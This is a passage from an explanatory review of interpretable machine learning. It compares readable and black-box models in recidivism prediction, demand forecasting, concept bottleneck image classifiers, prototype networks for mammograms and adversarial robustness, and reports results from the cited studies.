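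The two numbers are high partly because the outcome is hard to predict. Two models can disagree about a yes-or-no outcome only if one of them is wrong. If h₀ has an error rate of R and the rival's is at most R + ε, they can disagree on at most 2R + ε of cases. That limit is 66% for the Florida data, but it would be 7% if h₀ were wrong only 3% of the time. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) shows the same pattern for predicted probabilities. In simulated data, ambiguity rose from 1% to 21% as the two outcomes became harder to separate.

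This result complicates Rudin's argument that noise favours readable models. The noise that lets many models perform about equally well also makes an individual's prediction depend more on which one the developer happened to pick. Reading the chosen model doesn't reveal this, so a defendant can follow every step of a scorecard without learning that an equally accurate one would have given the opposite answer.

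Interpretable models make the problem easier to measure. For linear classifiers, Marx and colleagues could calculate ambiguity by using a solver to find, for each person, the most accurate model that reverses that person's prediction. When they trained 1,100 logistic regressions with different settings instead, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. Developers of black boxes usually have to rely on this kind of sampling, as in the search for less discriminatory credit models. Marx and colleagues didn't measure any black boxes, however, so their study can't show whether interpretable models are more or less arbitrary than black boxes.

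Adding a further requirement may not narrow the choice to one model. Marx and colleagues tried to choose among similarly accurate models by picking the one with the smallest gap in accuracy between African-American defendants and others, but 102 models were still nearly as good on both overall accuracy and that gap. They recommend reporting ambiguity alongside the error rate, and suggest that a developer could give people with conflicting predictions the favourable one, or decide not to use the model at all.

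### Using the rivals

Having many good models can also be useful. On the Florida data, Hsu and colleagues found an average of about 850,000 short trees within one percentage point of the best, counting a small penalty for size. When they designed an attack against the best tree, trees that made similar predictions tended to fail too, but trees whose predictions differed more from the best tree's held up better. A bank that discovered such an attack could switch to a different tree without retraining.

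They also found a privacy risk in publishing many of these trees, for instance to show a regulator that the choice was fair. A single short tree reveals little about the people in the data, but with 100 training cases and up to 200 published trees, an attacker could reconstruct the training data more accurately as the number of trees grew, especially when the trees were very different from each other.

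*The Rashomon Set Has It All*, a study of short decision trees, found that the near-optimal trees almost always include some that match or beat specialised methods for robustness, stability, fairness or privacy. This suggests a developer could list the good trees once and search the list for each goal, instead of using a separate training algorithm for each. However, the study looked for one property at a time, and the most robust tree may not be the fairest.

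Another approach is to make a decision that works whichever tree is right. *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization* (Bonasera and Pisinger, 2026) applies this to restaurants that have to order supplies before they know the demand. A tree estimates demand from similar past days, but trees with nearly the same accuracy can disagree about which days are similar. The method looks for an order that meets its targets under as many of the good trees as possible. Compared with orders based only on the best tree, these orders still met their targets under trees with 17.6% more excess error, and the average cost of the worst 10% of outcomes fell by 8.3%. The average cost across all outcomes did not change significantly.

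### An interpretable forecaster and its generic twin

Demand forecasting is one of many problems in which the input is a series of past values. A simple forecaster can be as easy to check as an additive model. Suppose a power company predicts tomorrow's demand as 0.7 times today's plus 0.3 times that of the same weekday last week. If today's reading is 10 megawatts too high, tomorrow's forecast will be 7 megawatts too high and the next day's 4.9. If every reading could be off by up to 10 megawatts, tomorrow's forecast could move by at most 10 megawatts.

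Neural forecasters do not allow such a simple calculation, but a developer can still constrain the kind of forecast they produce. N-BEATS (Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues, 2019) is a chain of small networks. Each network uses the recent history to produce part of the forecast, along with an estimate of the part of the history it has accounted for. The model subtracts that estimate from the history and passes the rest to the next network. The final forecast is the sum of the parts.

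In the generic version, each part can have any shape. In the interpretable version, the early networks can produce only a slow trend, and the later ones only a repeating seasonal pattern:

trend = θ₀ + θ₁t + θ₂t² (and sometimes a cubic term)

season = a sum of sine and cosine waves

The user sees two curves, one for the trend and one for the season, which add up to the forecast. Oreshkin and colleagues compared the versions on three collections of series, including the 100,000 used in M4, a 2018 forecasting competition. The table gives the average errors as percentages of the true value for tourism, and of the average of the forecast and the true value for M4 and M3.

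| Data | Generic | Interpretable | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | 11.168 | 11.174 | 11.374 |
| M3 | 12.47 | 12.43 | 12.71 |
| Tourism | 18.47 | 18.97 | 19.35 |

On M4, the constraint made almost no difference, and both versions beat the winner of the competition. On the tourism data, the interpretable version did half a point worse. These results predate foundation models for time series, so they don't show how the interpretable version compares with today's best forecasters. Each result is also based on the median forecast of 180 models. That median doesn't generally equal the median trend plus the median seasonal component, so a single model would be easier to interpret, but it would probably be less accurate.

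N-BEATS is also only partly interpretable. People can see the trend and the season, but θ₀, θ₁ and θ₂ come from a deep network, and nobody can follow how it derives them from the history. The constraint makes the forecast smooth over time, but it does not guarantee that a small change in the input will have a small effect. If one wrong reading changes θ₁ from 0.5 to −0.5, the forecast trend will still be smooth but will go in the wrong direction.

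### Foundation models under attack

Time-series foundation models, like the tabular ones, can make predictions on new data without further training. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six time-series models by altering the 128 most recent values before each forecast. The next table shows how much the forecast error rose when an attacker could only submit inputs and see the forecasts.

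| Model | Electricity | Solar power | Weather | US births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 145% | 303% | 219% | 316% |
| TabPFN-TS | 53% | 164% | 125% | 250% |
| TimeMoE | 37% | 143% | 41% | 160% |
| Chronos | 5% | 63% | 19% | 111% |
| Moirai | 6% | 72% | 13% | 39% |
| UniTS | 0% | 6% | 4% | −1% |

An attacker with access to TimesFM's internals did far more damage, raising its error in forecasting solar power to about 50 times the original. Changes to the most recent values usually had the most effect. Giving the models a longer history improved their forecasts on unaltered data but also gave the attacker more values to alter. Under one attack, lengthening the history from 128 values to 512 increased the error more than sevenfold.

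Some of these perturbations were large. The results average over several attack strengths, and the strongest could move every value by as much as the variance of the series. For a series with a standard deviation of 1, that is one standard deviation, much more than the error of a working electricity meter. Random errors would also do less harm than errors chosen to mislead the model.

Even so, the differences between the models indicate that a forecaster doesn't have to be interpretable to withstand small changes to its input. UniTS is as much a black box as TimesFM, but its error hardly changed in this test. When the attacker could see inside UniTS, its error rose by only 6% to 40% on the same four datasets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on several kinds of task made it more robust. Low sensitivity isn't enough by itself, though, since a model that always predicted the long-run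 average would be completely insensitive but of little use.

Users of a black-box forecaster can test how sensitive it is after it is built. *PAX-TS* (2025) describes a method that changes one feature of the series, for example raising its lowest point by 5%, and records how the forecast moves. Its developers applied it to seven forecasting algorithms on ten datasets. A power company could use it to find which features of recent demand its forecast depends on. But the method shows only the effects of the changes tested, whereas the weights of the simple demand formula give a limit on the effect of any change.

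The tests by Zhang and colleagues did not include an interpretable forecaster, so they can't show whether one would have been less sensitive. The two versions of N-BEATS would suit a comparison because they share most of their design and are almost equally accurate on M4. If the same changes to electricity or weather data moved the interpretable version's forecasts less, its restriction to trends and seasons would be the likely reason.

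## Image classifiers built on named concepts and stored examples: birds, knees and mammograms

Unlike the inputs to a credit model or a demand forecast, a single pixel means nothing by itself, so developers who want an interpretable image classifier have to constrain how the model processes pixels. One option is a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Another is a prototype network, which compares parts of a new image with parts of stored training images and bases its prediction on their similarity.

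Developers hope both designs will make shortcuts rarer, or at least visible. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for it, such as the background of a photograph.

### From image to concepts to label

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the prediction as

ŷ = f(g(x))

Here x is the image, g is a deep network that gives each concept a score, and f turns the scores into a prediction. In the test on knee X-rays, g scores ten things that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs or a narrow joint space, and f uses only those ten scores to grade the severity of osteoarthritis. In the test on birds, g scores 112 attributes and f is a logistic regression that picks one of 200 species. People can read the scores, but they can't follow how g gets them from the pixels. For the knees, f is itself a small neural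 network, so people can't follow the second step either.

Somebody has to label the concepts in the training images. After that, there are three ways to train the model:

- Independent training fits g to the labelled concepts, and separately fits f to predict the outcome from the labelled concepts. The two parts work together only at test time.
- Sequential training fits g first, and then fits f to the scores that g produces.
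- Joint training fits both at once, minimising the error on the outcome plus λ times the error on the concepts.

With a small λ, joint training can distort the concepts if doing so helps predict the outcome. If λ is zero, the model is an ordinary network, and its scores aren't trained to match the concepts they are named after.

Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 photographs of birds. The ordinary network in the table was trained without the concept labels. The last row shows a network that learned to predict the concepts as a side task but did not have to use them for its main prediction.

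| Model | Bird species correct | Typical error in knee grade (scale of 0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 80.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 82.5% | 0.441 |
| Ordinary network with concepts as a side task | 83.8% | 0.425 |

The bottleneck lowered accuracy by two to seven points on the birds and did not lower it on the knees. The last row suggests that the knee result came more from the extra labels than from the bottleneck, since the side task alone produced about 70% of the improvement. The extra labels were still useful, because the sequential model did about as well with a quarter of the X-rays as the ordinary network did with all of them.

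Koh and colleagues also analysed a simple case in which all the relationships are linear. Suppose there are d inputs and k concepts, and the random noise has a variance of σ_C² in the concepts and σ_Y² in the outcome. Given enough training data, the independent model's excess error, meaning its error beyond that of the best possible model, is at most this fraction of an ordinary model's:

((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

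With 10 concepts, 100 inputs, and variances of 1 for the concepts and 4 for the outcome, the fraction is 1.4/5, or 28%. The bottleneck therefore helps most when the outcome is noisy and depends on a few concepts that people can label reliably.

In the same experiments, the researchers also tried a post-hoc alternative, using a linear formula to recover the concepts from the ordinary network's internal values. This method had a typical error of 0.68 on the knee concepts, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models, and got 9% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3%. A developer who knows which concepts matter therefore gets better results by training for them from the start.

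### Correcting a concept

A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can correct the bone-spur score, and the model then recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concept values with the labelled values. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Bird identification also improved a lot, but only after they corrected several groups of attributes, chosen in random order.

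No radiologist took part, and the simulation assumed every correction was right. Knees are also an especially favourable case because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade.

Independent training did slightly worse when no concepts were corrected but gave the best results when all ten were, because its f had learned from true concept values, which are what a person supplies. With joint training, when the researchers reduced λ from 1 to 0.01 for the knees, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. The scores no longer measured the concepts they were named after, and f had learned to rely on what they measured instead.

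### Birds on changed backgrounds

To test for shortcuts, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new scenes. In the training data, each species always appeared against one kind of scene. All the robins might be against the sky, for example. They shuffled the scenes for the test data, so the robins might all be on grassy plains instead. The table compares these models' accuracy with that of models trained and tested on the original photographs.

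| Model | Original photographs | Changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 82.5% | 37.3% |
| Joint | 80.1% | 51.8% |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 50.4% |
| Independent | 76.0% | 51.8% |

The concept models did 13 to 15 points better than the ordinary network when the backgrounds changed. Nobody inspected or corrected the models, so this is direct evidence that the constraint itself can make a model more reliable. The constraint helps because many species share each attribute. In the training data, one scene predicts each species perfectly, but birds with black wings appear against many scenes, so no single scene predicts black wings.

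The concept models still got about half the birds wrong. The protection also depends on the choice of concepts, as the researchers acknowledge. In real photographs, most birds with webbed feet are probably on or near water, so a network could learn to predict webbed feet from the water.

### How concept scores carry extra information

The design assumes that a concept score contains information only about its concept. Suppose a model has to tell crows from ravens. Both have black wings, so the true answer to "black wings?" can't separate them. But if g gives crows a score of 0.95 and ravens 0.85, f can separate them perfectly with a cut-off at 0.90. A reader would see two high scores for black wings and no reason for the different predictions.

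Researchers call this leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) classifies it as a form of shortcut learning and notes that a score affected by leakage can't be read as the probability that the concept is present.

The clearest evidence comes from *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026), which compares six recent concept models with an ordinary network on three datasets. Three use soft concepts, which can carry graded information, and three use hard concepts, which are either yes or no.

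| Dataset | Hard concepts | Soft concepts | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

PartImageNet has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, all of them parts of objects. A model given the true yes-or-no answer for all 40 was right only about 12% of the time. The soft models were right more than 70% of the time, so most of their accuracy must come from something other than which parts are present. They also identified the parts correctly in 98–99% of cases, so a developer who checked only concept accuracy and final accuracy would think that these models worked as designed.

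Other tests check for leakage directly. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes keeping only concepts that are irrelevant to the task and measuring how much accuracy remains. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead reassigns the concept labels to the wrong images and retrains the model. The labels then contain no information about the image or its class, so a model that still predicts the class well must be getting the information another way. In the paper's tests, its own model showed no leakage. A label-free model, whose concepts come from a language model instead of human labelling, leaked strongly because its final step could infer the class from small differences in the concept scores.

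A third method, from *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), puts a number on the problem for each concept:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

I(ĉ; y) is how much information the predicted score gives about the class, I(c; y) is how much the true concept gives, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the class. If crows and ravens are the only two species, the true answer for black wings is yes for both, so it gives no information about the species. The scores of 0.95 and 0.85 fully identify the species, so the leakage is 1. If the model rounds both scores to yes, the leakage is 0.

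This number can be misleadingly low. It is calculated one concept at a time, so it can miss information spread thinly over many concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.108 for the leakiest of four designs. A design called ECBM scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so it doesn't rely on information leaking through them.

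### Attempts to stop leakage

The simplest remedy for leakage is to round every concept to yes or no. Alshami and colleagues found almost no leakage in these hard models. Rounding didn't reduce accuracy on the birds, where the 112 attributes are enough to tell most species apart, but it reduced accuracy by at least ten points on Pascal-Part and more than sixty on PartImageNet. Those losses measure how much the soft models depended on information that nobody had named. A developer can recover some of the accuracy without relying on leakage by adding concepts, but people then have to label them, and the model takes longer to read.

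Some other changes raise accuracy by loosening the bottleneck. Concept embedding models describe each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), this tends to increase leakage and may leave the model less interpretable than a standard concept model. Other designs add a bypass, a second route from the image to the prediction for whatever the concepts miss. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that closing the bypass can make predictions substantially worse, so in those models the concepts account for only part of the decision.

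### What leakage does to the reliability claim

A concept model should resist a change of background because information about the background can't pass through the bottleneck unless the scores leak it. The changed-background results may reflect such a leak. The joint model was four points more accurate than the independent one on the original photographs, but the two were equally accurate with changed backgrounds. Only joint training lets g adjust its scores to help f. If part of the joint model's advantage came from such adjustments, we would expect it to shrink when the backgrounds changed, although Koh and colleagues did not test this explanation.

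The bird labels are another weak point. People disagreed about the attributes in individual photographs, so the researchers gave every bird of a species the same list, decided by majority vote. A network can therefore score well on the attributes by recognising the species first and then reproducing its list, which reverses the intended order.

In recent tests, Alshami and colleagues used artificial pictures that replace one attribute of a bird with another. The concept models detected the new attribute in only 28–34% of cases, which is worse than chance, and detected that the old one was missing in 50–61%. A model that had learned to look at the wing would detect a change in its colour, so these results suggest that the models had not reliably learned to look at the parts their concepts name.

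The team also made heat maps of the pixels that most affected each concept. One common method put only 26–40% of the heat on the correct part of the bird, and only 6–7% on the correct part in Pascal-Part, where the parts are smaller. These maps are post-hoc explanations and depend on the method. Another method put 53–68% on the correct part of the bird but did barely better on Pascal-Part.

The result for changed backgrounds holds despite leakage, since even the joint model beat the ordinary network by a wide margin. But it can't be assumed for other concept models without repeating the test, even if they have high concept accuracy. The claim is safest for models with hard concepts and independent training, provided that the concepts are sufficient for the task. If the concepts are insufficient, these models lose the most accuracy.

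### Concepts from a language model, and gender bias

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so newer versions get a list of concepts from a language model and use CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, to score how well each concept fits an image. Such a model could in principle also be fairer, because if it classifies images using only concepts like "a stove" or "a piano", it can't use a person's face or clothes.

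Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, using 20,792 photographs of men and women performing 200 everyday actions. GPT-3 supplied nearly 2,000 candidate concepts. They compared concept bottleneck models with a black box that used CLIP's representation of the image directly.

They measured how much each model exaggerated the link between gender and action. They first checked how well one could guess a person's gender from the action that the model predicted. They then subtracted how well one could guess it from the true action, after adding random errors to the true labels to make them as inaccurate as the model's predictions. The difference is the bias that the model added to what was already in the data.

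| Model | Accuracy | Added bias |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Concept model | 41.5% | 8.2% |
| Concept model, strongest concepts only | 43.4% | 7.8% |
| Black box, debiased | 42.8% | 7.2% |
| Concept model, strongest concepts only, debiased | 42.7% | 6.3% |

The plain concept model lost 2.6 points of accuracy and was only slightly less biased. The likely reason is leakage. In one example, a photograph of a person frying food, the concepts with the most weight were sensible, such as stove, kitchen and oven. But 332 concepts contributed to the prediction, and when the researchers kept only the top 25, the prediction changed from "frying" to "cooking". The 307 weakest contributions together mattered about as much as the eight strongest, and people can't interpret a pattern spread over that many concepts.

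Reading the concepts and deleting the suspicious ones didn't help much. To find them, Tong and colleagues trained the model to predict gender and looked at the concepts with the most weight. Some were obvious, such as a necktie for men and a blouse for women, but the lists also included clay for men and a goal for women. When the team deleted biased concepts and retrained the model, it was no fairer than before, because it got the same information from the remaining concepts. Caruana advises deleting a suspect term only after training for the same reason. Deleting about 50 concepts without retraining reduced the added bias by up to half a point and accuracy by about 0.6 points. The bias fell so little because the information about gender was spread over so many concepts.

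Two other changes worked better. One keeps only the strongest concepts in each image and sets the rest to zero, which leaves less room for a hidden pattern. This version had less bias than the black box and came within a point of its accuracy. The other is adversarial debiasing, the method that narrowed the gap in approval rates at the Southern European lender. It reduced bias by about 1.5 points in every model, including the black box, which became fairer than any concept model without debiasing. The debiased concept model had 0.9 points less bias than the debiased black box at almost the same accuracy, which is the best evidence here that a concept bottleneck can make a classifier fairer.

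Tong and colleagues studied one kind of bias in one dataset. They did not compare accuracy for men and women, and they note that most research on fairness in images is about faces, where results may differ. Even the most accurate of these models was wrong more than half the time.

### Comparing a mammogram with stored examples

A concept-based model needs a name for each concept, but a radiologist may find it easier to point to an example than to describe what makes the edge of a tumour look dangerous. A prototype network instead compares each patch of an image with a small set of example patches stored from the training images, and adds up the similarities. It explains its classification by showing which parts of the new image look like which stored patches.

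*IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to masses that radiologists had already found in mammograms. Its model first classifies the mass's margin, or edge. A circumscribed margin is clearly defined, an indistinct one is fuzzy, and a spiculated one has spikes growing into the surrounding tissue, which often means cancer. The model then predicts whether the mass is malignant from the three margin scores alone, so it also has a bottleneck.

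A deep network turns the image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches, each described by 512 numbers. Every stored prototype is also a list of 512 numbers, taken from a patch of a real training image. If d is the squared distance between a patch and a prototype, their similarity is

log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

where ε is a small constant. With ε at 0.01, a patch at a distance of 0.1 has a similarity of 2.3, and one at a distance of 9 has a similarity of 0.1. The model averages the nine most similar patches for each prototype. The finished model has 11 prototypes: four circumscribed, three indistinct and four spiculated. A weighted sum of the 11 similarities gives each margin a score, and the last step is short enough to print:

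m = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

probability of cancer = 1 / (1 + e^−(m − 155)/100)

For example, a mass that scores 10 for spiculated and −5 for each of the others has m = 190 and a 59% probability of cancer. If the 10 is for circumscribed instead, m is −140 and the probability is 5%.

### Radiologists' markings as a constraint

Barnett and colleagues first trained a standard prototype network on mammograms. It classified the margins well, but often for the wrong reasons, because its prototypes responded to areas away from the margin. The usual remedy is more data, but they had only 1,136 images from 484 patients and excluded more than half of the images, mostly because surrounding tissue hid the margin.

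A radiologist marked the relevant part of the margin on 30 images. Training penalized the model whenever a prototype responded outside the marked area, or responded at all to a mass with a different type of margin. For the other images, the penalty applied only outside a rectangle drawn around the mass. The table compares this model with the standard prototype network and with VGG-16, a black box of the same basic design.

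| Measure | IAIA-BL | Standard prototype network | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for type of margin | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| AUC for cancer | 0.84 | not reported | 0.87 |
| Strongest response inside the mass | 94% | 51% | 45–53% |
| Strongest response on the marked part | 41% | 24% | 21–24% |

IAIA-BL was as good as the black box at classifying margins and slightly worse at predicting cancer. The test set had fewer than 80 images, so small differences between the models are weak evidence. Radiologists who estimated the probability of cancer for the same masses had an AUC of 0.91, though they had more information than the models.

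The last two rows show that the penalty worked as intended. The improvement is not surprising, because the penalty trains the model to respond in the right place, and the figures for VGG-16 come from post-hoc heat maps that may be wrong. Stronger evidence would be IAIA-BL losing less accuracy than VGG-16 on mammograms from another hospital or type of machine, where shortcuts tend to fail. The study couldn't test this because all the images came from Duke University's hospitals.

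Barnett and colleagues suggest that the black box's better AUC for cancer may come from a shortcut, such as estimating the patient's age from breast density. But age does affect the risk of cancer. Whether a model should use it depends on whether the radiologist wants a second opinion on the mass or the best overall estimate.

A prototype network's explanation also shows which two patches the network found similar but not why, because the 512 numbers that make them similar have no names. Two patches might match because of their spikes, their brightness or the way the machine processed the image. The markings reduce this problem by ruling out matches in the wrong part of the image, but a match in the right part can still be based on the wrong property.

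### A readable measure of asymmetry in place of part of Mirai

Mirai is a black-box model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from a screening mammogram. It predicts better than the standard clinical formulas. A convolutional network extracts features from four images, two of each breast. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, then combines the features into a risk estimate.

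In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) replaced the images of one breast with mirror images of the other. Mirai then consistently predicted a low risk, even for women with a lesion that needed attention, so it must depend heavily on differences between the two breasts.

They then built a simpler model, AsymMirai, around that fact. It keeps Mirai's convolutional network but replaces the transformer with a subtraction. It compares the features at matching places in the left and right breast, finds the small window where they differ most, and averages the largest differences from the two views to get the risk score. A radiologist can see the window as a red box on the mammogram, which marks the region used to compute the score rather than a guess made afterward.

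The main test used 41,988 screening examinations of 16,314 patients in Atlanta. The table gives the AUCs for all patients and for the two largest racial groups.

| Years ahead | All: AsymMirai | All: Mirai | African American: AsymMirai | African American: Mirai | White: AsymMirai | White: Mirai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
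| 5 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Mirai's AUC was 0.04 to 0.05 higher than AsymMirai's at every horizon, and every difference was statistically significant, although the paper describes the two models as performing similarly. For five-year risk, AsymMirai's AUC of 0.66 is 0.16 above chance and Mirai's 0.71 is 0.21 above, so AsymMirai loses about a quarter of Mirai's improvement over chance. Mirai evidently uses some information other than asymmetry.

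Both models were less accurate for African American women than for white women. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues attribute this to the convolutional network the models share, since African Americans made up less than 4% of the patients in the data used to train Mirai. The readable model changed only the last step, so it couldn't correct a fault in that network. Its accuracy gap was 0.09 to 0.11, compared with 0.06 to 0.08 for Mirai, but the groups had too few cancers to be sure the gap was wider.

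The red box did help identify mistakes. In one false alarm, an implant was missing from one of the images, and in a second false alarm, the patient was badly positioned. A radiologist who saw the box there could disregard the score. Mirai also gave the badly positioned patient a high score, but it outputs only a number, so nobody could have told why.

The box may also show when to trust the model. In 183 patients whose box stayed in nearly the same place from one screening to the next, the three-year AUC was 0.92. This figure is less impressive than it looks, because only five of the 549 patients with such a stable box developed cancer at all. The researchers had also seen how the AUC changed with the limit on the box's movement before they chose that limit.

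### Searching for a prototype model without a known fault

A radiologist who spots a bad prototype still needs a way to remove it. Setting its weight to zero can greatly reduce accuracy, and retraining the network takes hours or days and may bring the fault back in another form. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) offers a faster method, which searches a set of nearly equally good models, called a Rashomon set.

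Nobody can list all the good neural networks, so their method, Proto-RSet, keeps the deep network and the prototypes fixed and varies only the weights w in the last step. Near the best weights w*, the loss is approximately a quadratic function. The weights that keep it below a limit θ are then those for which

½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ θ − L(w*)

where H describes how sharply the loss rises in each direction. These weights form an ellipsoid, a stretched ball. To remove a prototype, the method takes the slice of the ellipsoid where that prototype's weight is zero, and any point in the slice is a model that still meets the limit. If the slice is empty, the user learns that no good model can do without the prototype.

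This differs from deleting the prototype because the other weights can adjust. Suppose two prototypes respond to nearly the same thing and each has a weight of 2. The loss then depends mostly on their total, so weights of 0 and 4 work about as well. In one case from the paper, removing one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another.

Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues tested the method with 31 people recruited online. The researchers had added a coloured square to the training photographs of 100 bird species, using a different colour for each species, and the network had learned prototypes that responded to the squares. Participants looked through the prototypes and removed those that focused entirely on a square, about 81 on average. Finding the corrected models took 2.1 minutes of computing time in total, compared with 94 minutes for an earlier method that retrains the network. Accuracy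 fell by 0.5 points, compared with 6.4 points when the researchers simply deleted the same prototypes.

So people without training can repair an image classifier once they know what is wrong. The experiment didn't test whether they would have noticed the fault on their own, because the instructions told them to look for coloured squares. Few shortcuts in medical images are as easy to see as these squares. The repaired models no longer relied on the squares, but they were no better at identifying birds.

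The researchers then tried a more realistic case, a model that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven types, some of them cancers. Ten of its 21 prototypes either responded to something other than the lesion or repeated another prototype. The researchers removed nine of these ten, and accuracy on the test images rose slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. The smaller model is easier to read, although the people who edited it were not dermatologists.

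Proto-RSet reported that the tenth prototype could not be removed. When the researchers removed it anyway, accuracy fell by more than twelve points, to 57.9%. The warning helps prevent that loss, but it also means the model relied heavily on a prototype that seemed to respond to the wrong thing. If the prototype is a shortcut, it also works on the test images, and the model could do much worse at a clinic where the photographs don't share the same feature. Searching the models with nearly equal accuracy can't fix this, because they all use the same deep network and prototypes. The method can add new prototypes from the training images and search again, but if the network has learned to represent the background better than the lesion, somebody has to retrain it, perhaps with a dermatologist's markings like those in IAIA-BL.

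## Neural networks trained to have smooth gradients

Concept bottlenecks and stored examples limit what an image classifier can base its label on. Developers can also keep an ordinary network and limit how sharply its output responds to each pixel. They hope this makes the network harder to fool and easier to interpret.

### Adversarial examples and the input gradient

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. In a photograph, the change is often too small for a person to notice. Attackers usually find this change using the input gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each pixel gets brighter. Researchers also use the gradient as an explanation, because it shows which pixels would change the output most. But for ordinary networks, a picture of the gradient mostly looks like noise.

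For a small change δ to an image x, the score changes in nearly a straight line:

score(x + δ) ≈ score(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient at pixel i. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε does the most damage by moving every pixel by ε in whichever direction lowers the score. The score then falls by about ε Σ |gᵢ|.

Suppose an image has 784 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and a network gives it an 80% probability of being a 7. Suppose also that the gradient of the log-odds is 0.02 or −0.02 at every pixel. An attack that changes every pixel by 0.1 (ε = 0.1) lowers the log-odds by 784 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 1.57, which lowers the probability to 45%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the probability by about one percentage point. If the gradient were half as large, the attack would lower the probability only to 65%.

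### Penalising the gradient

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, therefore trained networks to minimise

H + λ ‖∇ₓH‖²

H is the usual prediction loss, ∇ₓH is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty dates from 1992. The researchers expected smoother gradients to be easier to interpret and harder to exploit.

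They tested this on handwritten digits, house numbers from street photographs, and letters in many fonts. Among the penalties that kept at least 97% of the best accuracy on unaltered images, they chose the one that best resisted attack. When an attacker prepared the altered images on some other network, the penalised networks usually resisted large changes best. But they were still vulnerable to images computed from their own gradients, and those images fooled every other network too. An attacker could therefore train a penalised network and use it to make images that fool the defended ones.

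The evidence on readability is weaker. The penalised networks' gradients looked smoother and more intuitive to the researchers, who made no quantitative claim about them. They also showed 11 people images that had been altered until a network changed its answer, and asked for the two most plausible labels for each. They counted a network's mistake as reasonable if a person listed the same wrong label or found the image unrecognisable. On the handwritten digits, 41.8% of the penalised network's mistakes were reasonable, compared with 26.0% of the ordinary network's. On the house numbers, the figures were 81.5% and 63.3%. Neither difference was quite statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.08), and the researchers did not ask anyone to predict or explain what a network would do.

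### Training against attacks

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, came at the link from the other side. They used adversarial training, which looks for the weights θ that minimise the average of

max Loss(x + δ, y; θ), over all changes δ of at most ε

In each round, the algorithm finds the most harmful change to the training images and then adjusts the weights to classify the altered images correctly. The robust decision trees choose their splits on the same principle.

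Networks trained this way had readable gradients that followed the edges of objects, even though the procedure doesn't optimize for readability. Tsipras and colleagues reason that people ignore tiny changes to pixels, so a network trained to ignore them too has to rely on things that people can see. They call these experiments exploratory. Ross and Doshi-Velez had found that adversarial training made gradients only slightly more readable. The results may differ because Ross and Doshi-Velez trained against a one-step attack, while Tsipras and colleagues used one that takes many steps.

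Making the networks robust reduced their accuracy. The table shows accuracy measured in 2018 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Pixel values run from 0 to 255.

| Largest change per pixel | Unaltered, ordinary network | Unaltered, adversarially trained | Attacked, ordinary network | Attacked, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.2% | 89.6% | 1.0% | 69.9% |
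| 4 | 92.2% | 86.5% | 0.1% | 57.8% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 79.6% | 0.0% | 41.9% |

At the largest change, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 12.6 points, and the network still got most of the attacked images wrong. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) finds a similar pattern among 18 image classifiers with no special training, where the more accurate ones were easier to fool.

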